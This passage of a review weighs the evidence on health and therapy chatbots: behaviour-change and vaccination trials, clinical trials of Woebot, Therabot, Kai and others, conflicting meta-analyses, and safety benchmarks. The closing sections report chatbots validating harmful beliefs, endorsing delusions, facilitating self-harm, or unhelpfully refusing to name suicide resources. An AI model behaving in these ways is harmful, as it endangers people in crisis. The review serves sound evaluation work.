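Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the leaflet's effect lasted and the chatbots' effects did not, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the table suggests. At 45 days, the usual-style chatbot's effect narrowly missed statistical significance, a direct comparison found no reliable difference between that chatbot and the leaflet, and almost a third of the participants had stopped answering.

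No group was clearly more likely to report that the child had been vaccinated, but the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect. Only 82 parents across the four groups reported a vaccination by day 45. The odds were 1.7 times as high with the usual-style chatbot as with no message (confidence interval 0.9 to 3.3), so the data fit both no effect and a tripling of the odds. Parents also had to find an appointment within the 45 days, which is a short time.

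Other trials described by Sehgal and colleagues did find changes in behaviour. In a Chinese trial, parents who could consult a chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the HPV vaccine for their children than parents who got nothing. Chatbots used within organised health services in China have also increased pneumococcal vaccination among older people and HIV self-testing. Comparing the HPV chatbot with nothing was a weaker test than comparing it with a good leaflet, but bookings and vaccinations are more useful outcomes than ratings. The chatbot may have worked partly because parents could ask questions as they arose. A single three-minute conversation with a stranger's chatbot doesn't offer that, and it can't remove the practical obstacles to getting a vaccine.

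### Giving people reasons or asking for theirs

The study that best isolates the effect of conversation itself concerns a different habit, social media use. *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,719 social media users to one of four conversations with an AI interviewer. One was a control, and another gave unsolicited advice and information about social media use. The other two used motivational interviewing to draw out people's own reasons. In the "change focus" version, the interviewer concentrated on reasons to change, while in the "decisional balance" version it also explored reasons to carry on as before. If a user said that scrolling ruined her sleep, the interviewer might ask "What would be different if you slept better?" in the change focus version, and "And what do you enjoy about it?" in the decisional balance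 version.

All three persuasive conversations made people more motivated to change and more aware of the downsides of social media. The change-focused version had the largest effects. More than two weeks later, participants reported using social media less.

This ranking differs from the one in the experiments on political opinions, where facts and evidence did best. The difference makes sense because someone with no strong view on a housing policy may lack information, while most people who scroll too much already know how it harms them. In the petition experiments, asking people to make a plan also produced more signatures than giving them facts about the issue. Because the control group also talked to an AI, the effect can't come merely from the novelty of being interviewed by one. It could still be partly a demand effect, since people who have explained why they should scroll less may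 not want to admit that they haven't. Phone records of screen time would be a better test than self-reports.

### Conversation, reminders and tracking

Of the 43 studies that Fu and colleagues reviewed, 16 combined the chatbot with something else, such as an activity tracker, clinic visits or a weight-management course. A trial that compares such a package with nothing can show whether the whole package works, but not whether the chatbot was needed.

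In the analysis by Feng and colleagues, chatbots that sent check-in reminders had larger effects on behaviour than those that didn't. The analysis included only six trials, though, and the two kinds of chatbot may have differed in many other ways. Fu and colleagues provide firmer evidence about design from a randomised comparison of two chatbots. They report that a chatbot with cues and rewards increased physical activity more than a similar one without the full set of rewards. Both groups had a chatbot, so the gain came from features that a simple habit-tracking app could also offer.

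Whether a chatbot uses speech or text may also affect how well it works. In a four-week trial with 42 cancer survivors, a spoken AI coach increased activity by 1.14 SD and a text-based one by 0.35 SD. Groups this small give very imprecise estimates, and the interval for the text version ran from −0.39 to 1.10. The result justifies a larger trial but doesn't yet show that voice is better.

It is also unclear whether human contact adds anything. The diabetes trial found equal success rates with and without a coach, but EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching*, a report on a follow-up study, emphasises that patients still value a human relationship when they try to change their habits. People may like having a coach without losing more weight because of it, and those who would benefit most from one may be too few to change the average. A trial that gave everyone the same scale,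 tracker and reminders, then added a chatbot for some and a human coach for others, could measure what each contributes.

### Beyond the first few months

Only five of the 33 studies with behavioural results in Fu and colleagues' review followed participants after the programme ended. In one smoking study, the benefit still seemed large after a year, but the published figures compare later weeks with week nine rather than with a control group, and the participants also saw doctors. Two trials of stress chatbots found no consistent reduction in stress 12 weeks after the programme ended. Feng and colleagues found too few comparable follow-ups to pool.

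Use tends to decline long before any follow-up. More than half of the trials in their review lost over 20% of the chatbot group, and users commonly complained that the conversations were repetitive. The typical user of the diabetes app opened it on 98 of 330 days, and less often as the year went on. Records of app use don't show whether people stopped because they were bored or because they had learned what they needed, so a decline in use doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot failed.

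*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, scheduled to begin in autumn 2026, in which an algorithm will send exercise suggestions to 75 people for 36 weeks. The algorithm's reward is how people feel about being active, which they report in a weekly questionnaire, because those who enjoy exercise are more likely to continue. The algorithm also accounts for the chance that each extra suggestion will annoy the user and make later ones less effective.

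## Clinical trials of therapy chatbots

Unlike trials that count walkers' steps or test smokers' breath, trials for depression and anxiety mostly have to rely on how participants say they feel. The measured benefit therefore depends heavily on what the comparison group received.

### The first Woebot trial

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports a trial of Woebot in 70 American students aged 18 to 28, recruited through a university's social media. The trial randomly assigned 34 students to two weeks of Woebot, with up to 20 sessions of scripted CBT, and directed the other 36 to an e-book. Depression improved by 0.44 standard deviations more with Woebot than with the e-book, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*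 (Im and Woo, 2025), a review of 14 studies. Anxiety did not differ clearly between the groups.

An effect of 0.44 SD would mean that the average Woebot user ended up less depressed than about two thirds of the e-book group. But the e-book group lost more of its participants. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) later used scores from the trial for 31 of the 34 Woebot users and only 25 of the 36 people with the e-book. Woebot's real advantage was larger than it looked if the students who gave up on the e-book felt no better, and smaller if they left because they had recovered. Darcy, one of the three researchers, had created Woebot.

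### Therabot and the 51% fall

In March 2025 Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published their trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI*. They argued that companion chatbots can be engaging but "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (quoted in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025). They recruited 210 American adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got Therabot for four weeks and 104 went on a waitlist. The average user sent 260 messages and spent just over six hours with the chatbot.

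The figure that travelled furthest was a 51% average fall in depressive symptoms among people who used Therabot. This is not the effect of the treatment. Many people who join a trial at a low point would have recovered somewhat anyway, and the waitlist group shows how much. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, gives the changes in depression scores for both groups:

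| | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall with Therabot | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
| Average fall on the waitlist | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Difference | 3.50 points | 3.71 points |
| Waitlist fall as a share of the Therabot fall | 43% | 53% |

The group without the chatbot improved about half as much. If the 51% refers to the same people as these scores, and both groups started at about the same level, Therabot itself accounts for a fall of 24% to 29%.

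Percentage falls are also a bad way to compare conditions. Therabot's standardised effects against the waitlist were practically the same for depression, anxiety and concerns about eating and weight, at about 0.85, 0.84 and 0.82 SD. Im and Woo list average falls of 51%, 31% and 19% for these conditions, which wrongly suggests that Therabot works far better for depression than for eating disorders.

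These are large effects for a four-week program, and the participants had more serious symptoms than those in most chatbot trials. But the comparison group was a waitlist, which can make a treatment look better than it is, and the trial can't show how much of the 3.5 points comes from that. The waitlist group also improved, so waiting can't have prevented recovery altogether.

Jacobson told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers", and that six hours of use was equivalent to about eight therapy sessions. No group in the trial saw a therapist, so the first claim compares the results with those of other trials, whose patients and control groups differed, and the second compares only hours. In the journal, the team wrote more cautiously that larger clinical samples are needed to confirm the result.

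### Kai and group therapy

The largest of these trials did include human therapists. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. Kai is a generative chatbot that runs in ordinary messaging apps and combines CBT exercises with open conversation.

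After 12 weeks, anxiety scores on the GAD-7 were 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy and 2.15 points lower than on the waitlist. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 were 1.99 points lower than on the waitlist. Well-being was also better with Kai than with group therapy or on the waitlist. Kai had no detectable effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

A second report on the same trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, analyses 977 of the students and gives the average anxiety scores in each group:

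| Group | Before | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

Kai's users improved by less than a point while the other two groups got worse, and more than half of Kai's advantage comes from the worsening it may have prevented. Before-and-after scores for Kai's users alone would therefore make it look less useful than the trial suggests, whereas in the Therabot trial the fall in the treated group's scores exaggerated the effect.

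Kai did better than group therapy for anxiety, but group therapy did no better than the waitlist. Group therapy did help with depression, by 1.25 points compared with the waitlist, and Kai's further advantage of 0.65 points did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The groups may have had the wrong content for anxious students, or met too seldom. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would do better than a course of therapy designed for anxiety.

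In HCPLive's interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani, who led the trial and is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, said she would not describe the result as AI being "better than therapy". She suggested that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students, because the trial ran from April to October 2025, during what she calls a prolonged period of stress and uncertainty in Israel. Her explanation fits the scores, because anxiety rose by the same amount in the therapy and waitlist groups. If disappointment at having to wait had caused the rise, it should have been larger on the waitlist.

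HCPLive also reports that among students who began above the usual cutoff for clinical anxiety, 57.9% fell below it with Kai, 14.4% with group therapy and 9.8% on the waitlist. This sounds more dramatic than a difference of two points on a 21-point scale. A drop from 10 to 9 counts as a success because it crosses the cutoff, while a drop from 18 to 11 doesn't. The average student started in the mild range.

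The lack of an effect on PTSD makes the other results slightly more credible, because students who merely wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported improvement on every questionnaire. But PTSD scores started low and fell a little in all three groups, so there was less room for an effect.

Three months later, anxiety was still 2.0 points lower with Kai than on the waitlist and 1.6 points lower than with group therapy. Only 64% of the students answered the follow-up survey. Response rates were nearly equal in the three groups, which makes serious bias in the results less likely, though different kinds of students may have dropped out of each group.

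The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression no less than a clinician-led CBT group. The review gives no effect size for the trial and notes that the trial reported no significance testing, so it is hard to know how much less effective Woebot could have been without the trial detecting it.

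### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Comparing a specialised chatbot with a waitlist or therapy group can't show whether it is better than a general chatbot people already have on their phones. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested this with 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment.

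Forty-four people used ChatMind, a generative AI app for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a small next step towards what they want. The researchers asked them to complete nine sessions in three weeks. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT, then running mostly on GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist. They had nine conversations of at least ten minutes each. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires.

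| Effect compared with questionnaires only | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 SD | −0.44 SD |
| Depression and its effect on daily life (ODSIS) | −0.25 SD (not significant) | −0.12 SD (not significant) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.37 SD (not significant) | −0.27 SD (not significant) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | +0.12 SD (not significant) | +0.20 SD (not significant) |

ChatMind and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. This is awkward for a company that sells a therapy chatbot, but the trial was too small to show that the two are equally good. Kuta and colleagues based their sample size on an earlier trial of human therapists, which found an effect of 1.24 SD. With groups of 44 and 60, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.4 SD either way, roughly as large as the effect therapy chatbots usually have against weak controls.

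The researchers also counted a smaller share of ChatMind users as completing their sessions, 17 of 44 compared with 38 of 60 in the ChatGPT group. But they tracked ChatMind use through the app and relied on people to confirm their own ChatGPT conversations, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind's small advantages on anxiety and the second depression scale might become clear with a larger sample and a longer program.

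The group that only filled in questionnaires was in effect a waitlist, because everyone got access to ChatMind after three weeks and the promise of that access was the only reward for taking part. The trial may therefore overstate the benefit of both chatbots, though this matters less for the comparison between them.

By contrast, an earlier Chinese trial in Im and Woo's review found that, among 148 students, a CBT chatbot called XiaoE reduced depression more than either an e-book or a general chatbot. How well a specialised product compares probably depends on how capable the general chatbot is, and one that can lead a CBT exercise when someone asks for help is hard to outperform.

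Two British trials compared MYLO, a scripted problem-solving chatbot, with ELIZA, the oldest chatbot, as a control. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the results in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* and found no reliable difference in depression or anxiety, though the averages slightly favoured ELIZA. Typing out a problem and getting a question back may be enough to produce whatever benefit MYLO has. But the trials had no untreated group, so it is also possible that neither program helped.

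The two-week comparison of Woebot with and without generative elements had the best blinding of these trials. Campellone and colleagues kept both the 160 participants and the researchers from knowing who had which version, which was possible because both versions looked like Woebot. They designed the trial to study safety and users' experience, with no untreated group and no follow-up, so it can't show whether either version relieves depression. The trial does show that researchers can run a blinded test of a single chatbot component.

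### Rosie, a health chatbot for mothers

The longest trial found no benefit. Between October 2023 and December 2024, Norell and colleagues recruited 400 people across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, mostly from racial and ethnic minority groups. Half got Rosie, a generative chatbot that answers questions about maternal health. The other half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month. Gallagher reports these results after 12 months:

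| Outcome | Difference between Rosie and the book club | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | +0.10 points | −0.77 to 0.96 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.23 points | −1.05 to 0.59 |
| Sleep | +0.04 hours | −0.23 to 0.31 |
| Visits to emergency departments | 1.20 times as many | 0.83 to 1.74 |

The intervals rule out an average benefit of much more than one point on either questionnaire. This is good evidence that giving new mothers a health chatbot doesn't improve their mood on average. It is much weaker evidence about therapy chatbots, because Rosie was not a dedicated therapy program and most participants had too few symptoms to need treatment. Median starting scores were 2 out of 21 for anxiety and 3 out of 27 for depression. Therabot's 3.5-point effect could not have occurred in this group, because half of the participants would have needed a score below zero.

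Lack of use doesn't explain the result, since nearly everyone in the Rosie group asked at least one question, though the researchers paid them 50 cents per question, up to $45. Norell and colleagues point out that the book club may also have helped its members, who got books and could contact the study's staff. They suggest using such chatbots alongside ordinary care rather than on their own.

A chatbot built for therapy did a little better in a similar population. In a six-week trial listed by Im and Woo, 192 women who had recently given birth got either Woebot or usual care. PHQ-9 scores improved more with Woebot, but scores on the GAD-7 and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire designed for new mothers, did not. The ChatMind trial also showed a benefit on the PHQ-9 but not on a second depression scale, so relying on the PHQ-9 alone is risky.

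### Why the meta-analyses disagree

A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials into one average. Four that appeared in 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about therapy chatbots. Yuan and colleagues find a benefit for depression and none for anxiety. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, find a benefit for both. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, find no significant benefit for depression, and Shao and colleagues find one only when the control group got little or nothing. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms with the chatbot:

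| Review | Trials | Depression, SD (95% interval) | Anxiety, SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | −0.55 (−0.70 to −0.40) | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.14) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Not pooled |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Shao and colleagues, weak controls | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |
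| Shao and colleagues, another chatbot as control | 2 | +0.17 (−0.58 to 0.91) | +0.19 (−0.56 to 0.94) |

On depression, the first four estimates are close together. Huang and colleagues' average is larger than Yuan and colleagues', and it is not significant only because the trials in it disagree so much. (Their abstract gives a p-value of 0.01, which can't be right because the average's confidence interval includes zero. The correct value is probably about 0.10.) They estimate that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from −1.50 SD (an enormous benefit) to +0.58 SD (a considerable harm). An average over trials that differ this much doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular chatbot.

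Gong and colleagues' figure is the largest, partly because of how they calculated it. They compared how much people changed rather than how they scored at the end, and appear to have divided the difference by the standard deviation of the changes, which is usually smaller than that of the scores. Where a trial didn't report the necessary figures, they assumed a correlation of 0.85 between depression scores before and after. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, that correlation gives changes a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a benefit of 1.5 points is 0.30 SD by the usual method and 0.55 SD by theirs. For anxiety they assumed a lower correlation, which inflates the effect less.

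The reviewers also chose different populations. Gong and colleagues required at least mild symptoms at the start and criticised an earlier review for including two trials that did not require any, one of Woebot after childbirth and one in Malawi. Yuan and colleagues included both trials, describing the women in the first as clinically diagnosed and the adults in the second as having mild symptoms. The two trials supplied 639 of the 1,301 people in their analysis. If Gong and colleagues are right, almost half of those people could enrol without symptoms, and the effect on people who need help may be larger than the average across the whole sample.

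The reviews disagree most on anxiety, where Yuan and colleagues find no effect and Shao and colleagues find 0.44 SD. The main reason seems to be the Kai trial, by far the largest of the three or four comparisons in Shao and colleagues' analysis of weak controls. Kai's scores give about 0.48 SD for anxiety and 0.40 SD for depression against the waitlist, close to the pooled figures. The pooled figures therefore mostly reflect one trial, in which the waitlist group got worse. Yuan and colleagues updated their search in August 2026 but added no trials, so their average includes neither Kai nor Therabot. Eight of their ten trials tested chatbots that choose from stored replies, and several tested products that have since disappeared.

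*Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*, an influential earlier review, reported effects on distress of 1.24 SD for generative chatbots and 0.52 SD for those with stored replies. These figures come from different trials, with different people and controls, so the gap can't be attributed to the technology alone. Huang and colleagues compared chatbot types and found no significant differences in how many people completed the program.

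Control groups matter in all these reviews, but the evidence for Shao and colleagues' contrast between weak and strong controls is weaker than it looks. Their finding of no benefit against another chatbot rests on the two small trials of MYLO against ELIZA, and the interval includes a benefit larger than the one against weak controls. Yuan and colleagues excluded trials against other AI chatbots, so their average doesn't include that comparison. The ChatMind trial adds a little support for the contrast. So far, researchers have shown that a therapy chatbot is better for depression than a waitlist or a book, at least for some weeks, but have mostly failed to show that it is better than another chatbot.

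Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low or very low. Shao and colleagues rate theirs as low for comparisons with weak controls and very low for comparisons with other chatbots.

### Alliance and practice between sessions

If a therapy chatbot helps about as much as ChatGPT, the benefit may not come from its particular exercises. Psychotherapists have long thought that the therapeutic alliance, the patient's sense of a trusting working relationship with the therapist, explains part of their results. Some users seem to form a similar relationship with a chatbot. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it at about 3.6 on a standard questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, which Jacobson considers comparable to patients' ratings of human therapists. Kai's users rated it about as warm and competent as the students in group therapy rated their therapists, according to Shoshani.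 Those therapists, however, had to divide their attention among the members of a group.

In the Kai trial, students who reported a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more and improved more. In the statistical model, alliance had a moderate link with use (0.31) and a stronger one with improvement (0.58), on a scale where 1 would usually be a perfect link. These results can't establish whether alliance or improvement came first. A student who sleeps better after a week of breathing exercises may like the chatbot more because it suggested them. To test whether alliance causes improvement, researchers would have to vary it, for instance by giving some users a chatbot with the same exercises but a colder manner.

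Warmth may mainly keep people using the product. Huang and colleagues rated the chatbots in their 11 trials for six features. Chatbots that responded more to users' emotions, gave more structured feedback and interacted more often had higher completion rates, but the features had no consistent link with relief from depression. Campellone (2025) reports that the generative version of Woebot preserved users' relationship with the chatbot, but the trial provides no evidence that it strengthened that relationship.

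Shoshani puts more weight on timing. She told HCPLive that weekly therapy isn't available when someone panics at midnight or before an exam, whereas Kai can offer a two-minute breathing exercise, remember what triggered the last attack and check in unprompted. Students used Kai on an average of three days a week, and 61% were still using it in week 12. If the benefit depends on practising at the right moment, this would explain why Kai helped with anxiety while the weekly groups did not.

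The best-known evidence on practice between therapy sessions comes from England, where a generative tool called Limbic Care supported patients in group CBT in the National Health Service. Im and Woo report that the recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher among its users and that fewer of them dropped out. But the study of 244 patients was observational, and patients willing to do exercises on their phones between sessions may also be more likely to attend and recover. A randomised trial of the same arrangement would be valuable, because the papers on Kai and Rosie both recommend chatbots as an addition to care, but neither chatbot was tested as part of a course of therapy.

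Comparing heavy and light users within a trial doesn't show whether more use causes better outcomes. Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others and their anxiety fell further. In Shoshani and colleagues' model, use accounts for the whole link between loneliness and the larger fall. In the Rosie trial, heavier users slept half an hour longer but scored 1.6 points higher on anxiety. This doesn't mean Rosie made them anxious, since worried mothers have more questions, as the researchers themselves note. The same caution applies when heavier use is linked to better outcomes, as it was with Kai.

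### Blinding, developers and missing records of harm

In most of these trials, participants rated their own symptoms knowing whether they had been given the chatbot, so hope may have influenced their ratings. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* lists the lack of clinician ratings among the Kai trial's limitations. Ratings by clinicians who don't know which group each patient was in could provide a partial check, but they would make trials more expensive.

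Many of the researchers also had a stake in the product they tested. Darcy had one in Woebot, the Kai trial's lead researcher works for Kai's maker, and Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through an app with the same parent company as ChatMind. Staff of Woebot's maker co-wrote *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026). Developers often run the first trials of a new treatment, and having an interest doesn't make their results false. ChatMind didn't beat ChatGPT, for example, which was probably not the result its maker wanted. But developers who run a trial choose its comparison group, and a waitlist is the cheapest option and the easiest to beat.

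Trials of therapy chatbots have short follow-up periods. In the ten trials Yuan and colleagues reviewed, treatment lasted between one and 16 weeks, and only four trials followed people afterwards, for one to three months. Gong and colleagues found that the effect on depression fell from 0.55 to 0.32 SD by the last follow-up, and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. In the Therabot trial, the gap between the groups had not narrowed at eight weeks, which is encouraging, but depression often returns after months or years.

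Records of harm are the weakest part of this literature. Im and Woo's table of 14 studies lists safety as "not reported" for 13. The entry for the other study, of Therabot, mentions a protocol for detecting crises but gives no count of harms. Kuta and colleagues report that no safety incidents occurred. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined the Rosie trial, those given the chatbot later reported 1.4 times as many pregnancy complications as those in the book club (interval 1.02 to 1.92). Norell and colleagues suggest that chance or greater awareness of symptoms could explain the difference, which did not appear in other analyses of the trial.

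Trials this small can miss rare events even if they keep careful records. If none of 106 Therabot users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be almost 3%, or almost 30,000 people in a service with a million users. Researchers also tend to exclude the people most at risk. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone already in psychiatric treatment. People in both groups can still download a chatbot.

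## Evidence of harm: simulated patients, usage records, case reports and lawsuits

Because clinical trials can miss rare harms, researchers have also tested chatbots on simulated patients, surveyed users, and studied chat logs and medical records. Most of these sources can't show how often chatbots harm people, because they provide neither the number of people who used a chatbot nor the number who got worse because of one.

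### Therapy sessions with simulated patients and students

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, tested a chatbot before any patient used it. They instructed GPT-4o to deliver a session of behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people plan activities that may lift their mood. GPT-4o also played the 48 patients, aged 14 to 29, using case descriptions from a training clinic. Ten psychotherapists and advanced trainees then rated the transcripts on a scale designed for human therapists.

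The chatbot averaged 4.03 out of 6, where 3 counts as satisfactory, and 44 of the 48 sessions got the top mark for safety. The raters were less impressed by its clinical judgement. In one session, it accepted an evening nap as a helpful activity without considering whether it suited the patient. The two worst sessions were with patients who didn't follow the plan. One wanted general self-help advice and the other kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" Both times the chatbot answered the questions and lost track of the exercise.

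The high safety marks are weak evidence of safety. The descriptions of severely depressed patients included suicidal thoughts, but no simulated patient mentioned them in a session, so the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions. The raters also found the patients far too easy, giving them 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty. One rater pointed out that real patients usually start by saying they can't think of any activities.

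Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University recruited 65 students with problems such as perfectionism or a fear of giving presentations. Each had a 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 out of 66 points counts as competent. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot reached 40 points in only 30 of the 65 sessions. It did better than human therapists at showing empathy and worse at identifying a person's key beliefs and adapting the treatment to them.

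The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1 points, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies, but this gap depends on which human studies are counted. The preprint *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* reports that the chatbot scored about the same as the therapists in six high-quality studies and 0.52 SD higher than those in five medium-quality ones. The therapists' overall lead must therefore come largely from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest. For safety, the variation between sessions matters more than the average. The researchers had also excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosis.

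### Replies to people in a suicidal crisis

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated crises in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* by having a language model play six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each person had two versions, one thinking about suicide and one planning it. In mid-2026 these simulated users had 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with the public versions of six products. GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs, playing down the danger or taking the place of professional care.

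| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour | Average instances per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | About 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
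| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

Some of the averages can be calculated from other figures in the paper. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced at least one harmful behaviour in almost half of their conversations.

A chatbot could recognise the danger and still reply harmfully. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet all of its conversations with people planning suicide contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. GPT-5.5 did better with people planning suicide than with those only thinking about it, perhaps because the danger was more explicit.

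The exact figures are uncertain. An OpenAI model judged all the replies, including those of another OpenAI model. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not check how the judge applied them. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that rose most in companion apps when users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10% and over 75%.

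A chatbot can also fail someone without writing anything harmful. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and specified what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, the median model met 71.4%, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 41.2%. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% on calming the situation.

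In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step, such as naming a particular crisis service, though most of these conversations still pointed the user to some kind of human help. Of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis, about 6% ended with a reply that offered no such help, and about 2% never offered any. Scale AI, a data company in which Meta owns a large stake, created the test, and Meta's models took the top two places. A different panel of judges produced almost the same ranking, so biased scoring is unlikely to explain Meta's result.

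Test results also depend on how researchers access the model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares responses to the same questions asked through consumer apps and through the interface that software developers use. The models directly answered 4.6% of the most dangerous questions in the apps and 24.8% through the developer interface. Tests that use the developer interface may therefore overstate the risk to ordinary users.

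Refusing to answer can also be a failure. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which ChatGPT would not name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A test that counts refusals as safe would give that reply a perfect score.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports a frequently quoted finding from tests with simulated users, in which 34.4% of interactions with popular character chatbots led to psychological deterioration. A language model played the users, and deterioration meant a change in how it filled in questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. The result may be useful for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't mean that a third of real users get worse.

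### Delusions in long conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm from using chatbots, rather than inventing users. They selected 589 excerpts, typically about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had behaved in ways associated with delusions. They had other models write the next reply at each point in the excerpt, and a language model judged the replies.

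| Model | Replies with delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion | Replies that facilitated self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 0.0% |

Each column's percentages come from excerpts chosen because they showed that type of behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The selection also makes the original chatbots look worse than the rest. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts. Moore and colleagues suggest that the original products may also have had different instructions or a memory of earlier conversations, in which case the test would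 understate the risk in real use.

Differences between the newly tested models are more informative, though each model had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had steered. Newer and larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to express closeness to the user. The judge's verdicts matched human ratings only 78% of the time.

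The tested model was also less likely to discourage self-harm in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to do so in 30.0% of cases with the usual short excerpt and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. Most safety tests use conversations of a few turns, so they may not reflect how people with delusions actually use chatbots.

### Patients who already use ChatGPT

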